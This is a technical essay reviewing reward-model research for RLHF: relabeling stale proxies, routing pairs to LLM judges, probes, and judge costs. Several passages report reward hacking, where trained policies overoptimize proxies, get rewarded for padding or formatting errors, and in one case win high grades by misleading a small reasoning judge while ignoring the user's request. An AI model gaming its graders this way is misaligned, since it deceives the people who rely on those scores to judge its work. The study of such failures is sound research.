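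Tripling the number of labels from this level made no difference for stories. Ye and Benton mainly blame unstable training in later rounds. The version with the fewest labels also trained on each batch nine times instead of three, which may have helped it learn more from them. However, fine-tuning on a small number of labels at first reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert, so Ye and Benton recommend a large initial batch.

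To write a rubric, the expert model reads ten answers, along with its own assessments and the proxy's, and writes grading instructions to help the proxy agree with it. For stories, the system produced 20 rubrics and kept the three that agreed best with the expert on 800 labeled stories. Most of the labels were used to choose rubrics and check the policy, rather than to write the instructions. Later rewrites of the rubrics hardly improved the policy, apparently because prompt instructions could no longer correct the proxy's judgments of the policy's new stories.

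It is less clear that the later labels caused the gain on plans. Further rounds of fine-tuning often did little to improve the proxy's agreement with the expert, so the initial labels may account for most of the gain. A version with the same initial labels and no updates would show how much relabeling added. Ye and Benton also ran only one or two random seeds per method.

### Why scores alone did not last

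Ye and Benton also trained an ordinary reward model for stories, with an extra output layer that predicted the expert's score in one forward pass. It was trained on as many labels as the largest fine-tuned version. Its agreement with the expert rose sharply after every update, but the policy was overoptimizing it again within 200 training steps. The proxy that had learned to write critiques resisted overoptimization much better, with 800 steps between updates.

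One likely reason is that a critique contains more information than a score. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. A score also doesn't show whether a story lost points for its plot, its clichés or its ending, so a reward model can fit the scores using any feature that correlates with good stories. A critique identifies the faults, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn the wrong feature.

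Another experiment suggests that the critiques contained most of the information the proxy needed. Ye and Benton showed the proxy an expert critique and had it write its own assessment and score. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the critiques. The policy achieved about 80% of the gain whether or not the proxy had also seen the expert's scores.

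The other likely reason is that the more robust proxy also writes out its reasoning each time it scores a story. To get an undeserved reward, the policy has to produce a story that leads to a favorable written assessment, which may be harder than triggering a feature in a single forward pass. The comparison changes both the training labels and the scoring method, so it can't separate these explanations.

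The difference matters for a hybrid that relies on a fast reward model. If the critiques help because they are better training data, a developer could use them to train a model that still scores in one pass. If the benefit comes from reasoning at scoring time, the robust version needs many times more compute per sample, and a fast reward model will need frequent updates. The 200-step limit is the study's only result for a fast reward model.

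### Detecting that the proxy is out of date

A developer can update the reward model at fixed intervals or whenever a measurement shows it has become unreliable. Ye and Benton used fixed intervals for the fine-tuned proxies and found that results didn't depend much on the interval. For the less robust rubric proxies, they had the expert score about 100 new answers after every 50 steps. They updated the proxy if the average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check. In the story experiment, the policy wrote 64 stories per step, so the checks covered about 3% of the stories.

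The developer can also measure how well the proxy's advantages agree with the expert's. If $A_{\text{pr}}$ is the advantage of an answer according to the proxy, one small update changes the answer's probability by about $\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The expected change in the expert's average score $J$ is therefore

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\big],$$

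where $A_{\text{exp}}$ is the advantage according to the expert. If the two sets of advantages are positively correlated, the update should improve the policy.

In practice, the correlation usually predicted further improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse suddenly when the policy's answers become incoherent or far too long, which an estimate based on small changes doesn't capture. Measuring the correlation precisely also took about 1,000 labeled samples, ten times as many as checking the average once. The correlation was more useful for choosing between proxies built in the same way.

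A developer should probably err on the side of updating the reward model early. Ye and Benton found that overoptimization was hard to reverse once it had occurred, even with an improved proxy.

### Old labels and the choice of starting policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) examined this problem with much smaller models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models they trained had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model from its original checkpoint and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. Most results combine eight random seeds, far more than is usual in this field.

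Overoptimization decreased from round to round. With the first reward model, the average true score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200, and it became negative. When each round restarted from the original policy, the later reward models kept the score positive even at high divergence. But improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the distributions of the reward model's scores and the true scores moved apart again when the policy moved far from its starting point.

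The team tried three ways of choosing the labels for each new reward model: only the latest 1,000, all labels so far, or a mixed sample of constant size. Keeping all labels worked best. Part of the advantage must come from having more data, since the fourth reward model trained on 4,000 labels instead of 1,000.

Fresh labels also helped when the number of labels stayed the same. Retraining the reward model on only the latest 1,000 labels, and restarting the policy from the same point, produced clearly better results than the first round. The difference must therefore come from which policy wrote the labeled answers. This is the study's best evidence that relabeling does more than enlarge the dataset.

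Averaging the scores or weights of the reward models from all rounds worked less well than training on the labels from all rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, combining the scores worked better and came close to training on all labels.

Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable option. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become less varied by then, which left reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last policies led to steady improvement but couldn't rescue the worst runs.

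Ye and Benton's policies, by contrast, continued from the latest checkpoint and still achieved the full gain in the versions with the most labels. The timing of the reward model updates likely explains the difference. Wolf and his coauthors trained each policy well past the point of overoptimization, with a very weak KL penalty, before updating the reward model. Ye and Benton usually gave their fine-tuned proxies new labels before the policy had deteriorated that far.

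Ye and Benton also retrained the story policy from the beginning with proxies from different rounds. The second- and third-round proxies led to the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on answers from the starting policy, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later proxies agreed more after several hundred steps, on the kinds of stories that the earlier run had produced. A developer can therefore use one run to find a reward model's errors and another to train the final policy, although this means training the policy twice.

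### Updating after every batch

The rounds can also be much shorter. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters from Google's Gemma family. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated people's choices between answers. The team compared four procedures:

- The offline version collects all labels on answers from the starting policy, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
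- The periodic version collects 25,600 labels at a time from the latest policy. It then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all labels so far.
- The online version updates both models after every 64 labels, without starting over.
- The exploration version works like the online one but also chooses which pair of answers to label for each prompt.

Periodic updates improve on offline training, and shorter periods improve on it more, but each period requires a complete training run. Updating both models a little at a time avoids that cost. It also brings a problem of its own, since earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with a small change to the policy update. If $p$ is the reward model's probability that an answer beats the other one in its pair, the update multiplies the usual gradient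 for that answer by

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

If the first answer in a pair has a 70% chance of winning, the factors without $\epsilon$ are 0.2 and −0.2. With an $\epsilon$ of, for example, 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so training reinforces good answers slightly more than it suppresses bad ones.

The exploration version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version with 200,000. Fresh answers, frequent updates, the changed policy update and the choice of pairs combined to produce this tenfold reduction. The offline version was the weakest of the four procedures, so a developer who already relabels periodically should expect a smaller reduction. The same simulator produced the labels and evaluated the policies.

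The paper also projects a thousandfold saving in labels at one million labels. That figure comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 prompts available for training, and testing it would require training the offline version on a billion labels.

Retraining the reward model more often can give worse results. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which retrains the reward model on reweighted old labels, updating it every 100,000 samples worked better than updating it every 25,000 or 50,000. The training algorithm uses a second network to predict the average reward, and the method resets that network with each new reward model, so frequent updates leave it inaccurate for much of the run. RLOO and GRPO calculate the average from the group of answers instead, so they should avoid this problem.

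### Which answers to label

In the exploration version, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which form 120 pairs, and the simulator labels only one of them. The reward model has 100 small output networks on top of a shared network, and each gives its own probability that one answer beats the other. The system selects the pair for which these probabilities vary most:

$$(y_1, y_2) = \arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_k\big[p_k(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

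This variance measures epistemic uncertainty, so selecting high-variance pairs avoids those where all 100 networks score the two responses as equally good. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Labeling that pair would have improved the reward model very little. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

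Each of the 100 networks has a fixed, randomly initialized companion network whose output is added to its own, so that they don't all learn the same thing. Training cancels the random part where labels are plentiful, but elsewhere it remains and makes the predictions differ. All these additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

Selecting pairs this way produced the best results of the four procedures, but Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting informative samples. They compared random selection with selecting the answers for which ten grades from the proxy varied most relative to their average, and with selecting those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither alternative improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. Two prompts written from the same samples differed more than the selection methods did on average.

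The two results don't necessarily conflict. Ye and Benton selected samples from about 100 candidates and used them to write rubrics or as examples in a prompt, which can hold only five to ten. Asghari and colleagues selected thousands of pairs and trained the network on them. The two groups also measured uncertainty differently. A single proxy's grades can vary because its written reasoning varies, even when more training data would not change its average grade.

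Selecting examples by disagreement doesn't save any labels, because the expert must label every candidate before the system can find the largest disagreements. It makes sense only when the reward model can train on just some of the labels the expert has already supplied.

A developer who selects answers for labeling by the reward model's uncertainty should still have the judge label some answers at random. Otherwise the reward model's confident errors are unlikely to enter the training data, just as an uncertainty gate is unlikely to send them to the judge.

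### Reusing old labels

A developer who can't afford new labels can give more weight to the old ones that are still relevant. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this with importance weighting. When the reward model retrains for the current policy $\pi_t$, each labeled pair from the starting policy $\pi_1$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}.$$

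A pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely to write it than the policy that produced it. With enough data, this weighting produces the same reward model as fresh labels would, but with limited data, a few pairs can dominate. If an answer has 200 tokens and each token is 5% more likely under the current policy, that answer alone multiplies the pair's weight by about 17,000.

The language-model experiments therefore use a much weaker version, which limits the weights and raises them to the power 0.001. If one pair has become $e^{100}$ times less likely while another has not changed in likelihood, the first still gets about 90% of the second's weight. The reward model thus trains on almost the same data as before.

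On a summarization task, the full method still reached an average win rate of 73.6% over three random seeds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. When GPT-4.1 nano was the judge that supplied and evaluated the preferences, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% in a single run.

Most of this improvement may come from changing the KL penalty rather than from retraining the reward model. Each time the method retrains the reward model, it also resets the penalty's reference point to the latest policy, which allows the policy to move further. In a test with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%, resetting the reference point without changing the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. Weakening the usual KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

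Reweighting also can't supply labels for answers that the starting policy never generated. If the policy later develops a new kind of padding, there are no old pairs to reweight, so the reward model needs fresh labels to learn that the padding is worthless.

Other methods use fresh answers but take the labels from the reward model itself. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, treat the highest-scoring answer in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one and update a small part of the reward model after every step. If the top answer scored highest because it was padded, the update strengthens the reward model's preference for padding. When they retrained only the output layer this way, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.4% to 31.0% for a policy with 8 billion parameters, but the win rate on a summarization task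 fell from 75.3% to 66.9%.

Their full method also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations of each answer, and it reached 34.5% and 81.6% on the same tests. These representations evidently helped the reward model, whose accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels each answer by comparing its score with the average that the reward model expects for the prompt. This raised average accuracy on six test sets from 76.0% to 77.3%. Such methods can make a reward model more consistent, but they provide no outside evidence that could correct a confident mistake.

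### Relabeling compared with routing

A verdict from a router like Xu and colleagues' corrects one pair, while a label can correct many, so the two methods suit different errors:

| Error of the reward model | Routing uncertain pairs | Relabeling a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| A subtle mistake that takes careful reasoning to find | Corrected if the pair reaches the judge | May remain if a small network can't learn to find such mistakes |
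| Overrating a common style with high confidence | Usually missed | Corrected after the next update if the network learns the pattern |
| Overrating a rare kind of answer with high confidence | Usually missed | Probably missed until the policy writes more of them |
| Uncertainty about a new kind of answer | Corrected at once if the pair reaches the judge | Uncorrected until the next update |

A reward model can learn from a few hundred judge labels that a closing summary adds nothing to a short answer. But it probably can't learn to check every step of a long proof in one forward pass, however many proofs the judge labels. A developer would do better to fix the first kind of error by retraining on fresh labels and handle the second by sending pairs of responses to the judge.

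Retraining and routing also use judge calls differently. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, 1,500 new labels supported 500 steps of training, during which the policy wrote 32,000 stories. With the same 1,500 calls, a router could have checked only three pairs per step. Retraining makes better use of the calls when the reward model makes the same kinds of errors on many answers. If every error is different, a label does little to improve the scores of other answers.

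When the judge penalizes a flaw in one answer, the next answer with that flaw still gets the same inflated score unless the gate sends it to the judge too. Retraining the reward model on fresh judge labels corrects it for longer, though not indefinitely. In the story experiment, the correction lasted less than 200 steps for the model trained only on scores, while the model trained on critiques went up to 800 steps between updates. Xu and colleagues' runs had only 76 updates, although with larger batches, so they may have ended before staleness became a serious problem.

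Relabeling also makes the judge's errors last longer. Other labels mostly cancel its random mistakes, but if the judge consistently favors flattering answers, the reward model learns that bias and applies it to every sample, including those a router would never have sent to the judge.

A developer can combine routing with retraining by reusing the judge's verdicts on routed pairs as training labels. These labels will mainly cover pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, so the developer should also have the judge label a random sample of the other pairs. The routing threshold needs adjusting after each update, because the retrained reward model will be less uncertain about the kinds of answers it has just learned to score. With the old threshold, fewer pairs would go to the judge, whether or not the new scores are right.

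None of these experiments compared routing and relabeling with the same number of judge calls. Such a test would need four policies trained from the same starting point: one with the reward model alone, one with routing, one with relabeling, and one with the judge scoring every sample. Training would also have to last long enough for the original reward model to become less accurate on the policies' outputs, because the main advantage of relabeling would not show in a short run.

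## What a hybrid saves, and when a single scorer is the better choice

A test that gave routing and relabeling the same number of judge calls wouldn't show which is cheaper, because calls differ in length, some delay training while others run in the background, and a judge on the developer's own hardware costs about as much when idle as when busy. A gate that avoids 80% of the calls may therefore save far less than 80% of the cost, and sometimes the judge alone or the cheap scorer alone is the better choice.

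### What to count

Even without a gate, the number of judge calls depends on whether the judge compares answers in pairs or scores each one separately. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used eight answers per prompt, and training took about six times as long with pairwise comparisons as with separate scores. Few gates save that much, but comparisons may still be worthwhile, since *RRC* got its best policies by counting how many comparisons each answer won.

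A judge that checks answers against a list of criteria can score one criterion per call or the whole list at once. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compares the two methods using two small policies, two judges and four test sets. Scoring the whole list in one call is much cheaper but produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially toward criteria near the start of the list.

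Calls also differ in how many tokens they use. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning at different lengths. On the scale for agreement with the larger model, 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Reasoning | Tokens per verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 982 | 89.3 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| Short | 43 | 79.9 |

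Medium reasoning uses 80% fewer tokens than long reasoning, while the gate in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* saved 22.5% on average. But policies trained with less reasoning did worse on average, and overoptimization was most severe with the shortest reasoning.

Hosting the judge can take as many GPUs as training the policy. The same study used 32 GPUs for each, even though its judges had only 4 or 8 billion parameters. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judges took up about 3,840 GPU-hours. A gate would leave many of the judges' GPUs idle, which saves money only if the developer gives them up or finds other work for them. The developer must also keep enough GPUs for busy periods, when the policy starts writing unfamiliar answers and the gate sends a larger share of them to the judge.

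Finally, a gate takes work to set up and maintain. In the earlier experiments, setting a threshold took about 100 to 500 labeled pairs, and the developer has to set it again when the reward model or the policy changes enough. Someone also has to build and maintain a second scoring path and check that the two kinds of score are compatible. The amount of work hardly depends on the length of the run, so a gate makes more sense for a long run, or for many similar ones, than for a single experiment.

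### Waiting for the slowest call

In the simplest training loop, the update can't start until every score has arrived, so a single slow judge call delays the whole step even if most calls finish quickly.

Suppose the judge's server can run every call at once, and the length of a call follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds. The expected length of the longest of $n$ calls is then

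$$10\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)\ \text{seconds}.$$

Judging all 1,536 pairs in one of Xu and colleagues' batches would take 79 seconds. Judging only the 92 pairs that their most selective gate sent to the judge would take 51 seconds, so the gate removes 94% of the calls but only about a third of the wait. The actual time saved would be smaller, because the gate sends the judge uncertain pairs, which tend to take longer.

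A gate saves the most time when the judge's server is overloaded, because the wait then falls almost in proportion to the number of calls. If the server can handle only 200 requests a minute, 1,536 calls take almost eight minutes and 92 take about half a minute.

A hybrid can also limit the wait by abandoning slow calls to the judge and using the score it already has from the reward model. With a 30-second limit, the system in the example would abandon about 5% of the calls. But these are probably the hardest pairs, for which the developer most wanted the judge's verdict.

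Asynchronous calls also reduce the wait, because the system can send each answer to the judge as soon as the policy finishes it, while the policy is still generating the others. This doesn't change the update, and only calls still running after the policy finishes the last answer cause a delay.

The system can also start an update before all the verdicts are in. RLOO and GRPO compare answers within a group, so one missing verdict holds up the other answers to the same prompt but not the rest of the batch. The late groups can join the next update. By then the policy has changed slightly, so the algorithm multiplies each advantage by the ratio

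$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

usually with limits on how far it can move from 1. The correction becomes less reliable the longer a verdict takes. Dropping the late groups would be simpler, but it would gradually remove difficult prompts from the training data.

Asynchronous calls let the judge score responses while the policy generates others, but they don't reduce the judge's total computation. A gate can therefore still lower fees and electricity use. But it no longer speeds up training once the judge can finish scoring in the time the policy spends generating.

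### A judge that costs too little to ration

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a large judge can add to the cost of a small training run. The policy answers questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The judge assigns credit to individual searches when an answer is right, but it doesn't affect the reward itself.

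The judge is GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For each search, it checks whether the results contained new and relevant evidence and whether the policy's reasoning was sound. In a successful attempt, only searches that pass both checks receive credit, and the total credit stays the same. The judge's labels matched a person's on 93 of 97 searches.

Adding the judge raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on 400 hard questions from 29.9% to 31.4%. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without it. Wang and colleagues describe this as 33% more time, but GPU-hours rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. The judge's GPU accounts for about half of the extra 23.3 GPU-hours, and running the policy's four GPUs for 2.9 hours longer accounts for the rest.

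A gate could recover only part of this. The table's figures were calculated on the assumption that all the extra time comes from the judge and is proportional to the number of calls.

| Setup | Hours | GPUs | GPU-hours | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on every search | 11.7 | 5 | 58.5 | – |
| Gate sends 20% to the judge | 9.4 | 5 | 46.9 | 20% |
| Same gate, with five runs sharing the judge | 9.4 | 4.2 | 39.4 | 33% |
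| No calls, judge's GPU still reserved | 8.8 | 5 | 44.0 | 25% |
| No judge | 8.8 | 4 | 35.2 | 40% |

For a single run, avoiding 80% of the judge calls would save 20% of the GPU-hours, or a little over two hours on the five GPUs. Few developers would build a gate for that saving, since the policy would also lose 0.3 percentage points if the gate kept 80% of the judge's benefit.

The judge is cheap to run because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token and fits on one GPU. A hybrid is harder to justify with this kind of judge than with a commercial model billed by the token.

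This system could also skip some judge calls without an uncertainty estimate. When an attempt fails, all its searches get equal weight regardless of the judge's output. When all four attempts at a question succeed, their advantages are zero. Skipping the judge in both cases would leave every update unchanged. A developer should look for such calls before adding a gate.

The judge's benefit is uncertain too. Both policies trained for 200 steps, so the one without a judge used much less compute. The extra 23.3 GPU-hours would have been enough for about 130 more steps of ordinary training, and the experiment doesn't show whether those steps would have helped as much as the judge.

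### A probe in place of a judge

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for using a cheap scorer alone. Each science question in the experiment has its own weighted criteria, about seven or eight on average. One criterion for a question about stars requires the answer to explain that fusion releases energy by converting mass.

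Their scorer is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model. The language model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, reads the question, the answer and one criterion. It writes nothing. The probe takes the list of numbers $h_j$ that represents the last token and turns it into a probability that the answer meets criterion $j$:

$$p_j = \sigma(a^\top h_j + b), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

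Training fits only $a$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The reward $R$ is the average of the criteria's probabilities, weighted by each criterion's importance $w_j$. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 0.65. Yes-or-no verdicts with a cutoff at 0.5 would give 0.8 and discard the uncertainty about the second criterion.

GPT-4o labeled 500 answers, giving 3,766 verdicts in total, for about $2.43. In hybrid terms, the probe is a distilled reward model that needs the judge only before training begins.

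The probe evidently uses information in the small model that the model's written verdicts don't convey well. When the model wrote verdicts, it tended to accept answers that mentioned the right topic but missed the specific requirement. On a fixed set of answers, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.443 with written verdicts and 0.835 with a probe, measured by macro-F1, which counts met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1. A probe trained on labels for only 100 questions reached 0.805.

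Xie and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using several scorers. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded the policies' answers to 100 new questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232. The agreement figures in the table come from probes with more labels than the probes used in training, and the average rewards come from a sample of 32 answers at the end of each run.

| Scorer in training | Agreement on fixed answers | Average reward it gave | Policy's score from GPT-4o |
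|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 8 billion parameters | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Judge, 8 billion parameters | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The smaller probe trained a better policy than the judge did and cut judging time by 91%, from 24.98 hours to 2.33. The whole run became only 21% shorter, falling from 11 hours and 12 minutes to 8 hours and 52 minutes, because many judge calls had run in parallel and the rest of the training loop took as long as before. A gate in front of the 8-billion-parameter judge could therefore have shortened the run by at most about 21%, and the probe saves that much without a gate.

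The probe's lead over the judge, 0.643 to 0.594, is less secure. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662, overlap widely and don't account for variation between training runs. GPT-4o both labeled the probe's training data and graded the policies, which favors a scorer that has learned GPT-4o's standards. The judge had no such training, and it gave verdicts without writing any reasoning. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6, but they didn't compare the probe-trained policy with the judge-trained one.

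The average rewards suggest that both probes had begun to overrate what their policies wrote. The smaller probe gave its policy an average of 0.911, while GPT-4o gave it 0.643. The larger probe gave almost every answer the maximum, while GPT-4o gave that probe's policy 0.506, and one of the policy's answers consisted partly of repeated formatting errors. The judge's average was much closer to GPT-4o's. The averages come from different questions, so these gaps are only rough. The larger probe's scores were also so similar within each group that they gave GRPO little signal beyond noise.

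Longer runs could make this worse. The scorers that led to overoptimization in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* wrote no reasoning, like the probe, and neither a larger scorer nor criteria from a stronger model prevented the overoptimization. Those runs lasted up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, while the probe's run lasted 800 steps with 32 answers each, so it may have ended before overoptimization set in.

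How well the probe works on other material is a separate question, and the results are mixed:

- When half of the fixed answers came from two unfamiliar language models, agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741.
- A probe trained on science criteria reached 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine.
- On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the probe-trained policy answered 38.8% correctly, up from 33.5% before training.

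The first result matters most for training, because the model's answers keep changing as it learns. At this price, though, a developer could easily buy new labels during the run.

At the price of the original labels, GPT-4o could have graded all 25,600 answers from the run for about $124. That is probably less than the cost of an engineer's time to build and test a gate. It would also have provided the missing comparison, a policy trained on GPT-4o's own verdicts. The reasons to choose the probe over GPT-4o are therefore speed and independence from a commercial provider, and the savings matter only in much larger runs.

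### When the judge is a poor standard

Measuring the recovered share makes the judge's quality the goal, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* shows how misleading that can be. The setup resembled Gao and colleagues' experiment. GPT-oss-120B served as the gold standard, labeling the smaller judges' training data and grading the policies.

On fixed answers, a 14-billion-parameter scorer that did not reason agreed with the standard, GPT-oss-120B, slightly more often than a 4-billion-parameter judge that did (87.8 against 85.9). But the smaller judge was better for training: policies trained with it received grades from GPT-oss-120B that kept improving, while those trained with the larger scorer ended up with poor grades. This improvement depended on teaching the judge to copy GPT-oss-120B's reasoning. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone were nearly as accurate on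 fixed answers, but policies trained with them also deteriorated.

When the research team read the answers, they found that the policies were earning high grades by misleading the small reasoning judge instead of doing what the user had asked, even though the judge had done very well by the usual measure. Rewriting the judge's instructions several times did not solve the problem. One of these policies also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, where the evaluator was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the policy's training.

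Using a different language model for evaluation, as Xu and colleagues did, therefore protects less than it seems to. Their runs were probably too short for this problem to appear, since the grades in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before they jumped. A developer who sees such a jump should have people read the answers before trusting the grades. A gate doesn't help, because it can at best reproduce the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

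Judges can reasonably disagree, which limits how much precision is worth paying for. Xie and colleagues measured GPT-5's agreement with GPT-4o at 0.853 on a sample of 99 answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe scored 0.835 on a different sample, so it was almost as close to GPT-4o as another strong judge was. An expensive gate that closed the remaining gap might only be copying GPT-4o's peculiarities.

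An accurate judge can also be less useful for training. Zhang and colleagues found this when they compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt received the same reward. If six of eight answers get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the rewards give GRPO no signal for ranking those six.

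Compared with true-or-false verdicts, ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings. The overall count is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. But the result is consistent with the larger probe's failure. A scorer has to separate the answers in a group, and accuracy on a fixed set is a poor measure of how well it does this.

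In the same experiments, judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage was clearest with the weaker judge, perhaps because a bad explanation can't influence a verdict that comes before it. If the judge doesn't reason privately first, the developer could stop it right after the verdict and get the same rewards with a fraction of the tokens. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* did find a benefit from reasoning, but its judges had learned to reason from a much stronger model, while the weaker judge here was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters.

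### Asking the judge more than once

A judge can give the same answer different scores on repeated calls. Averaging several calls reduces this random error, but each extra call uses budget that could have gone to judging another sample.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, work out how to divide a fixed number of calls among items whose scores vary by different amounts. If the scores of item $i$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the average of $n_i$ calls has a standard error of $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n_i}$. To keep the largest error small, the next call should always go to the item with the highest

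$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}.$$

Suppose two items have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the budget is 100 calls. Splitting the calls evenly gives standard errors of 0.14 and 0.42. The rule gives 10 calls to the first item and 90 to the second, which makes both standard errors 0.32.

The judge's variability isn't known in advance, so the practical version first makes about 20 calls on every item to estimate it. Saha and colleagues simulated this on 1,000 answers, drawing each verdict from that answer's 30 stored ratings. They report that the method needs about half as many calls as an even split to reach the same worst error. In their results, 50,000 calls with the method did at least as well as 100,000 evenly divided calls in four of eight combinations of judge and rating criterion, and somewhat worse in the other four.

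Making 20 judge calls per answer just to get started is too expensive for a training run, and those calls are usually more useful elsewhere. In the earlier worked example, a first judge call raised the chance of a correct verdict by 40 percentage points on a doubtful pair and by about nine on a confident one. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, two more calls and a majority vote raise its accuracy to 97.2%, a gain of 3.6 points per additional call. In practice, calls share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. By this estimate, a developer should get a first verdict even on the confident pairs before paying for a second one on the doubtful pairs.

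Repeated calls also don't remove a judge's consistent biases. The rule may direct these calls to pairs of about equally good answers, where a judge's verdicts probably vary most but the choice hardly matters.
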